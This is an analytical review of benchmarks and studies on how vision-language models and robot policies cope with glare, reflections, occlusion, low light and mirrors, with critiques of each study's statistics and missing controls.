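A benchmark's name may not reveal how its images were made, as *DocPTBench* shows. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) test VLMs under what they call physically constrained visibility, but every image is a computer rendering. The VLMs must determine whether a person is present and what the person is doing.

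It states severity in a useful physical unit, the number of pixels that cover one metre at the person's distance. The simulated camera gives 187.5 pixels per metre at 5.4 metres and 43.8 at 23 metres, where a person 1.7 metres tall is about 75 pixels high. A tester can calculate this for a real camera, although real lenses and sensors may blur detail that the rendering keeps.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, combine found, edited and newly collected images. They test 16 VLMs on scenes of the kind a robot might encounter, and sort the difficulties by four factors:

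- **Material:** transparent, shiny, dark or heavily patterned surfaces
- **Viewpoint:** unusual angles, small objects and objects cut off by the edge of the image
- **Lighting:** images or parts of images that are too bright or too dark
- **Geometry:** occlusion, clutter, stacked objects and objects bent out of shape

Reflections thus count as a material problem, glare as a lighting problem and occlusion as a geometry problem. The 7,183 examples come from three sources:

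| Source | Examples | Origin of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 2,927 | Already present in the selected images |
| Image-editing models | 2,596 | Added to an ordinary image by software |
| Stock photographs and the researchers' own | 1,660 | Present when someone took the photograph |

Only the edited images have clean twins, so all the matched comparisons come from them:

| Model family | Before editing | After editing |
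|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The 24-point drop for Qwen3.6 is therefore the effect of computed degradations. An image-editing model may also alter details that should stay the same. The researchers checked every edited image by hand and corrected the labels where an object had moved, but a small loss of texture is easy to overlook. Scoring the models on images that the editing model was asked to reproduce unchanged would show how much of the drop comes from the editing itself.

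The tiny losses of Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 are a floor effect. Their low clean scores probably have more to do with the scoring than with their vision. Many of the tasks ask for a box around an object, and the main score accepts a box only if its overlap with the correct one is at least 95% of the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 3 pixels is enough to fail:

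97 / 103 = 94.2%

GPT-5.5 passed 80.3% of the box tasks at a 50% threshold, but 15.0% at a 95% threshold. Molmo2-8B passed only 0.1% at the stricter threshold, although it hit the object 49.5% of the time on the pointing tasks. With a looser threshold, the scores of such models would have more room to drop, and a robot's designer could better judge whether the model had found the object.

### Scores by type of difficulty

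The full benchmark also has scores for each type of difficulty. Three are close to the subjects of a glare, occlusion and reflection test:

| Model | All examples | Part of image too bright | Occlusion | Confusing reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.1% | 71.0% | 69.1% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2% | 65.9% | 58.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.8% | 54.1% | 58.7% | 31.1% |

Each column uses different images and a different mix of tasks, and most of the images have no clean counterpart, so the scores aren't evidence that reflections harm these models more than glare does. The images with reflections may score lower because they come with more box tasks. For the same reason, scores above the overall average don't mean that glare or occlusion helps.

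Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's score on the planning questions looks like an error or a leak. It answered 99.8% correctly, compared with 57.0% for GPT-5.5 and 53.8% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model. The questions may have been in its training data, or the answers may be guessable from the text alone. Running the model without the images would test the second explanation.

Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the images. In their method, one model identifies the difficulty, an image editor tries to remove it, and a VLM answers from both versions. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 43.2% to 49.0%. But the repairs were made with Qwen-Image-Edit, one of the two editors used to add the difficulties to the edited images, so it may be unusually good at undoing its own changes. Reporting the gain on real photographs alone would avoid this problem.

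### Choosing camera settings for a VLM

When a photograph lacks the detail needed for recognition, taking another may work better than repairing it. *Measurement Plasticity* tests this on the ImageNet-ES photographs of a television and on the later set of photographed prints. It uses the VLM CLIP as a classifier, so the results measure recognition, not question answering.

The method starts with photographs at all 27 camera settings and gives each a score for how closely it resembles ordinary pictures:

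S = −(1/L) Σ (‖μ_l − μ_l,ref‖² + ‖σ_l² − σ_l,ref²‖²)

Here μ_l and σ_l² are the mean and variance of the numbers that layer l of CLIP's image encoder computes from the photograph. The values marked "ref" come from ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the sum covers the first three layers (L = 3). The five photographs with the highest scores are kept. Software crops and flips each to make 64 versions, selects the 3% of all the versions with the most confident predictions, and chooses the answer by a vote among those predictions.

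| Photographs used | Television | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 52.6% | 39.5% |
| Auto exposure with the best software adaptation | 58.2% | 41.7% |
| Five settings chosen at random, then voting | 86.5% | 61.9% |
| All 27 settings, then voting | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| Five settings chosen by the score, then voting | 87.9% | 67.3% |

The same model scored 89.0% on the original picture files. Adapting CLIP after taking an auto-exposed photograph recovered only a few points of the lost accuracy, while voting over photographs taken at other settings recovered nearly all of it on the television pictures.

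The scoring formula contributed little, since using all 27 photographs was less than a point worse. Even five random settings beat auto exposure by 34 points on the television pictures, which fits the earlier evidence that auto exposure handled these pictures badly. The formula also benefited somewhat from using reference pictures from ImageNet, the same source as the test pictures. With web images as the reference, a version without specially tuned prompts scored 82.45% on the television pictures, the same as the older Lens method with the same CLIP model.

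The paper concludes that software can't recover what the sensor failed to record. This is true of a saturated or completely black area, but the experiment doesn't prove that this loss explains the low scores. The software adaptations added random changes in brightness and colour but didn't correct each photograph to a suitable brightness. A dark photograph may still contain a faint toucan that CLIP misses because it was trained on well-lit pictures.

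A tester could find out why a model fails on dark photographs by brightening them all to the level of the successful ones, starting from the raw sensor data if the camera saved it. If accuracy recovered, the sensor had recorded enough detail and the fault lay in the processing or the model. If it didn't, the sensor probably hadn't recorded enough, and only a different exposure would help.

*Allegory of the Cave* (2026) makes a similar comparison with VLMs. Its benchmark has 2,183 examples covering low light and extreme contrast. Each example pairs a finished image with a version derived from the raw readings of the same photograph. The method also gives the model the exposure, aperture and ISO, because a dark object in a long exposure can produce the same reading as a bright one in a short exposure.

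Raw sensor readings also improve simulated tests. *DarkQA* (2025) tests VLMs on questions about indoor scenes darkened by software. The software reduces the light and adds sensor noise while the image's values are still proportional to light, then produces the finished image. The researchers checked the results against real pairs of photographs taken in normal and low light, which most simulated benchmarks don't do. The VLMs did consistently worse as the scenes got darker. Programs that brighten dark images sometimes helped, but the benefit was unstable and depended on how dark the scene was.

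## Robot policies built on multimodal models

Mistaking a reflection for an object causes a VLM to give one wrong answer, but it causes a robot policy to send an arm to the wrong place, and the policy's next images depend on that movement.

### How images become movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs. OpenVLA, an early open model, feeds the image into a language model that outputs movements instead of words. For each part of a movement, it picks one of 256 steps that divide the range of possible values. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs exact values for several movements at once. π0 starts from random values and refines them into a sequence of movements.

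A world action model predicts future images as well as movements. It uses the current view both to locate objects and as the starting point for its predictions, so a degraded view can cause errors in both. A world-model planner predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

A general model can also control a robot by calling tools. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's two arms, and a tool that moves a gripper to given coordinates. Astra must estimate those coordinates from the images, without depth data. Ordinary software plans the path, and the next message Astra receives reports how far from the target the gripper stopped. A reflection can therefore lead Astra to choose the wrong coordinates, but if something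 then blocks the arm, the reported distance may reveal it.

In all these designs, glare and reflections affect the cameras but not the joint sensors. The legged robot in *PROOF* could walk using its joint and balance sensors when someone waved a mirror at its camera, but a robot arm can't use those sensors to find a cup.

### Eight tasks with and without mirrors

In November 2026, researchers at Peking University published *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, which measures how reflections affect five robot policies. Most of the trials took place in simulation. The eight tasks included stacking blocks, folding clothes and inserting tubes. The researchers ran each task with no mirror, with one upright mirror at the edge of the table, with two upright mirrors at right angles, and with a mirrored tabletop.

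WALL-OSS is a vision-language-action model (VLA), and VPP2 is a world action model. Each of the four pretrained policies made three runs on each of five layouts per task, for a total of 120 runs per condition. Astra made one run per layout, for a total of 40 per condition. Layouts matched across conditions.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop in points (95% interval) |
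|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 (38.3 to 55.3) |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 (34.2 to 46.9) |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 (42.2 to 58.1) |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 (48.3 to 65.0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 (1.7 to 20.0) |

Mirrors reduced success much more on some tasks than on others. WALL-OSS covered blocks with cups in all 15 runs without a mirror and in none of the runs with one. It folded clothes in 87% of runs without a mirror and 60 to 73% with mirrors. The drop may have been smaller because cloth is large and needs less precise aim.

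The intervals come from resampling layouts within these eight tasks, so they don't show how much the drop would vary with other tasks.

### How much of the drop came from reflections

The study used matt panels to separate the effect of the reflection from that of the obstacle. These panels had a pale granite texture, and the researchers tested only WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with them.

The success rates with panels follow from the study's paired counts. For example, WALL-OSS succeeded in 26 of 120 runs with one mirror. In nine pairs it failed only with the mirror, and in four only with the panel, so it must have succeeded in 26 + 9 − 4 = 31 runs with the panel. The last column gives the result of an exact sign test on the two failure counts.

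| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Matt panel | Mirror | Failed only with mirror | Failed only with panel | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 9 | 4 | 27% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% | 16 | 7 | 9% |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% | 25 | 2 | Under 0.001% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% | 42 | 3 | Under 0.001% |

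With one mirror, most of the drop in performance had little to do with reflection. WALL-OSS dropped 42 points with a plain panel and only 4 more with a mirror. That 4-point difference could easily be chance, and the evidence that a mirror hurt Awomo-0.5 more than a panel did is weak. With two mirrors, the reflections clearly mattered, lowering WALL-OSS's score by a further 19 points and Awomo-0.5's by a further 33. The average drops in the first table therefore overstate the harm from reflections alone, at least for these two policies.

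The sign test assumes independent pairs, but each layout contributed three. In the worst case, Awomo-0.5's 42 mirror-only failures with two mirrors would come from only 14 layouts, and its three panel-only failures would come from three different layouts. That split of 14 to 3 gives a p-value of 1.3%, still below the usual 5% threshold. The same calculation for WALL-OSS gives a split of 9 to 2 and a p-value of 6.5%, slightly above the threshold. The test also can't show why the mirrors caused more failures, because a mirror differs from pale granite in brightness and pattern as well as in reflecting the objects on the table.

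The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, but its test also lacked a control. Some of the effect may come from the table's unfamiliar look rather than from the reflections. Testing a dark, glossy-looking surface that reflects no objects would help separate these two causes.

### Failures without contact and reaching for reflections

Collisions can't explain most of the failures that occurred only with the mirror. Across both policies and set-ups, there were 77 cases in which a policy succeeded with nothing added and with the panel but failed with the mirror. In 47 of them (61%), the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel. The most likely cause of those 47 failures is that the policy misjudged where the real object was.

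The evidence that robots reached for reflections is more tentative. In some failures with two mirrors, the robot touched both the mirror and the matching panel. In those cases, WALL-OSS spent 44% of its time against the mirrors and 24% against the panels, while Awomo-0.5 spent 32% and 5%. One would expect such persistence from a robot trying to grasp something behind the glass, but the comparison rests on six and seven pairs of runs.

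There is a more direct way to check. A flat mirror puts the image of an object at position p at

p′ = p − 2[(p − m) · n]n

where m is any point on the mirror and n is a unit vector perpendicular to it. A block 20 centimetres in front of the mirror appears 20 centimetres behind it. Some policies output a target position for the gripper, so a tester can record whether each target lies closer to p or to p′. Runs with the matt panel would show how often targets fall near p′ by accident.

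The researchers recorded how often the robots made empty grasps on the mirrored tabletop, meaning that the gripper closed and rose with nothing in it. The tasks were tube insertion, block stacking and an extra task, putting bottles in a bin. VPP2's success rate fell from 98% to 4%, and the share of its runs with at least one empty grasp rose from 0% to 96%. Awomo-0.5 and WALL-OSS also made more empty grasps, but the increase was much smaller.

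Another test placed a T-shaped block against a mirror so that the block and its reflection formed a single outline. The robot had to push the block clear. VPP2 failed all ten runs with two of the outlines, and covering the join with a matt patch didn't help. It succeeded in all ten when the simulator let its arm pass through the mirror. So VPP2 failed because the mirror was physically in the way, although reflections may have led it to push in a direction the mirror blocked. These trials used one starting position for each outline.

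### Mirrors in front of real robots

The real-robot trials used two other policies, the VLA π0.5 and the world action model FastWAM, on a Franka arm. The four tasks were putting produce in a basket, stacking blocks, turning over a bracket and inserting a cylinder. In each condition, each policy ran twice on each of five layouts per task, for a total of 40 runs.

| Policy | No mirror | Upright mirror | Mirrored tabletop |
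|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| FastWAM | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Both policies stacked blocks in eight of ten runs without a mirror and in none on the mirrored tabletop. π0.5 put produce in the basket as often with the upright mirror as without it.

These results confirm that mirrors can disrupt real robots, but they don't validate the simulator, because the policies and tasks were different. The real trials also had no plain panel for comparison, and the simulated results suggest that reflections may not explain the whole drop with the upright mirror.

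### Computed changes to a robot's view

Most robustness tests of robot policies alter a simulated scene or its images. *LIBERO-Plus* contains 10,030 altered versions of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. It varies seven factors, including light, camera position and image quality. It changes the light in the simulated scene before the image is drawn, including the strength of highlights on shiny objects. Its "sensor noise" category digitally corrupts the finished image with fog, distorting glass and three kinds of blur. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official protocol trains a policy only on the unaltered tasks and runs it once on each altered version.

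| Model | Unaltered | Light changed | Blur, fog or glass | Main camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 51.4% | 16.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 15.8% |

A camera on the robot's wrist seems to help a great deal when the main camera is obscured. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67% of runs. When they blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero. Testers should state which cameras a degradation affects, because a lamp that blinds the main camera may not affect the wrist camera.

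Newer policies handle many of these changes well, but progress is uneven. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% success with altered light and 84.0% with corrupted images. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on unaltered tasks, but 86.8% in altered light and 58.4% when objects are added or moved.

Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs and found that the combinations did more damage than independent effects would. Their measure comes down to comparing the success rate under both changes with

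s₁ × s₂ / s₀

where s₁ and s₂ are the success rates under each change alone and s₀ is the rate under neither. If a policy succeeds 96% of the time normally and 80% under each change, independent effects would give 67% under both. This is a further reason to test degradations in pairs, as in the warehouse example.

### Corruptions during training, and planners

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied 16 digital image corruptions to LIBERO tasks, including noise, masks over part of the picture and shifts of the whole image. Random masks lowered OpenVLA's success from 70% to 36% but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 97% to 95%. Shifting the image, which puts objects in the wrong place in the picture, lowered π0's success from 90% to 53%, whereas masks lowered it by less than 3 percentage points.

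With Gaussian noise, OpenVLA succeeded 65.5% of the time in the main tests but only 0.8% of the time in a comparison with other training methods, which used different settings.

The researchers then trained the models on corrupted images and instructions, and afterwards on clean ones. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 47% to 51% on the image corruptions used in training but stayed at 69% on the others, so training on one set of corruptions evidently gave little protection against others.

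Their small trial on a real arm is also a reason not to rely on simulation. Altering the colours of the images cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 96.5% to 94.5% in simulation, but from 18 of 20 runs to 6 of 20 on the real robot. The strength of the colour changes may have differed, and there were only two tasks, but the simulated result did not indicate such a large drop.

Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, followed ten degradations through a world-model planner that had to move a simulated drawer. Five altered the image, for example by darkening it or adding water drops, and five delayed, dropped or replaced frames. The researchers compared clean and degraded runs on the same 50 tasks. They measured how far a degradation changed the planner's internal description of the scene, and then calculated

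D₅ / D_context

where D_context is the initial difference between the clean and degraded descriptions, and D₅ is the difference that remains in the predicted future. Overexposure changed the description a lot, but only 8% of the difference remained. Replacing the newest frame with the previous one changed the description about a third as much, and 57% remained.

These internal measures didn't match the outcomes. Overexposure lowered success from 60% to 50%. A delay of ten steps disrupted the planner's ranking of possible movements far more, yet success rose to 66%. With 50 tasks, these changes are a net loss of five successes and a net gain of three, and the 95% intervals for the change in success include zero for all ten degradations. A second set of clean runs would show how many outcomes change by chance. The study helps locate where a disturbance fades inside a planner, but it can't establish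 which degradation is most dangerous.

### Would changed pixels have revealed the mirror problem?

Tests with blur, noise and masks probably don't show how well a policy will handle mirrors. These corruptions weaken the evidence of where an object is, whereas a mirror leaves that evidence intact and adds a sharp, convincing copy of the object somewhere else. None of the corruptions in the three studies does this. *LIBERO-Plus* comes closest by adding objects to the scene, but these differ from the target and had little effect on several models. Moving the target did much more harm, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where objects usually are.

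Changing pixels would also have missed the effect of the plain panels, because a picture of a panel can't block a robot's arm. But nobody has run the same policies on both kinds of test, so a policy's score under corruption might still predict its score with mirrors.

Imitating a mirror in software requires a 3D model of the scene rather than separate edits to each image, because the reflection has to move with the arm and be consistent across all three cameras. On a real robot, using a physical mirror is easier. A simpler test of whether a policy confuses copies with objects is to place a second, identical block just out of reach and compare the results with those for a block of another colour in the same place.

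### A real lamp and two extra objects

In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared three image encoders for robot policies by changing the light in front of a real two-armed robot. They trained one of the encoders, CAIP, mainly on 32,041 hours of video of human hands. The policies were identical except for the encoder.

The robot had to turn on a lamp, dispense soap and fold shorts. In one condition an extra bulb cast shadows across the workspace, and in another the researchers dimmed the normal light. In a third they added a red book and a colourful toy tower. They planned 12 trials of each task per condition.

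| Encoder | Original scene | Extra bulb | Dimmed light | Two extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| MVP | 52% | 6% | 17% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | 36% | 22% | 24% | 28% |

CAIP performed best in every condition, but it was not necessarily the most robust. In dimmed light it lost 47% of its original score, while Qwen3.5 lost 33%. With the extra objects, CAIP lost 35% and Qwen3.5 lost 21%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that Qwen3.5 started from a lower score, so it had less to lose.

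The scores must include partial credit, because CAIP's 68.75% on folding shorts would otherwise mean 8.25 successes in 12 trials. The clean scores match those in the paper's main results, so the clean runs may have been done on different days from the perturbed runs. The paper gives no lux values. Even so, an ordinary bulb and two household objects caused large drops in score, and most laboratories could set up the test in minutes.

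### Why Astra lost less

Astra touched the mirrors more often than any other policy, in 55% of runs with one mirror and 85% with two, yet its success fell least. This may be because it corrects itself. After a blocked movement, it receives new images and a message giving the gripper's distance from its target, and can then try another approach. In the test with the T-shaped block, Astra repositioned the arm after touching the mirror and pushed the block clear in all 15 runs. WALL-OSS did this in 18 of 45 runs and VPP2 in 8 of 45.

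Taking new images can't be the whole explanation, because the other policies do so too, Awomo-0.5 every 8 control steps and VPP2 every 24. The model itself clearly matters, not only the tool interface. In RoboDojo, the benchmark on which the mirror study builds, Zhang and colleagues tested Astra and the older GPT-5.5 with the same tools. Astra averaged 22.5% across 42 tasks, ahead of all 40 pretrained policies, while GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9%.

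Zhang and colleagues also degraded Astra's view in a pick-up task, using eight layouts that it had already solved. Astra still succeeded in all eight with the images upside down, in six with the main camera removed, and in three with only the right wrist camera. Because the test included only layouts Astra had already solved, ordinary variation alone could account for one or two failures.

One failure shows how much the budget can matter. With only the right wrist camera, Astra spent 15 calls ruling out other objects before it found the corkscrew, and it failed after 25 calls. In a rerun with a larger budget of calls and movement steps, it succeeded after 38 calls, using one arm to look and the other to grasp. The prompt had advised using an idle wrist camera this way, so Astra may not have worked out the method by itself.

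Execution budgets in the main mirror tests differed between policies, and the study warns against treating the results as a ranking. In the T-block test, every policy had at most 1,000 control steps, so extra movement time doesn't explain Astra's lead. But the simulated robot waits while Astra reasons, and the step limit doesn't include that time. On a moving production line, that delay could make the robot act too late.

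The missing panel control is a bigger problem. For WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5, most of the drop with one mirror also occurred with a plain panel. Astra's advantage may therefore come more from getting around obstacles than from telling reflections from objects. Its success fell most, by 17.5 points, on the mirrored tabletop, where there was nothing to get around, which slightly supports this explanation.

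A tester could separate these explanations by running Astra with panels as well as mirrors, with 10, 30 and 100 calls, and with and without the message about where the gripper stopped. If most of Astra's advantage disappeared without the message, the advantage would come mainly from feedback about blocked movements.

Learning from collisions is also much cheaper in simulation. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests of Astra on real robots after it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. A real-robot mirror test should therefore limit the arm's speed and force, and count contacts as well as successes.
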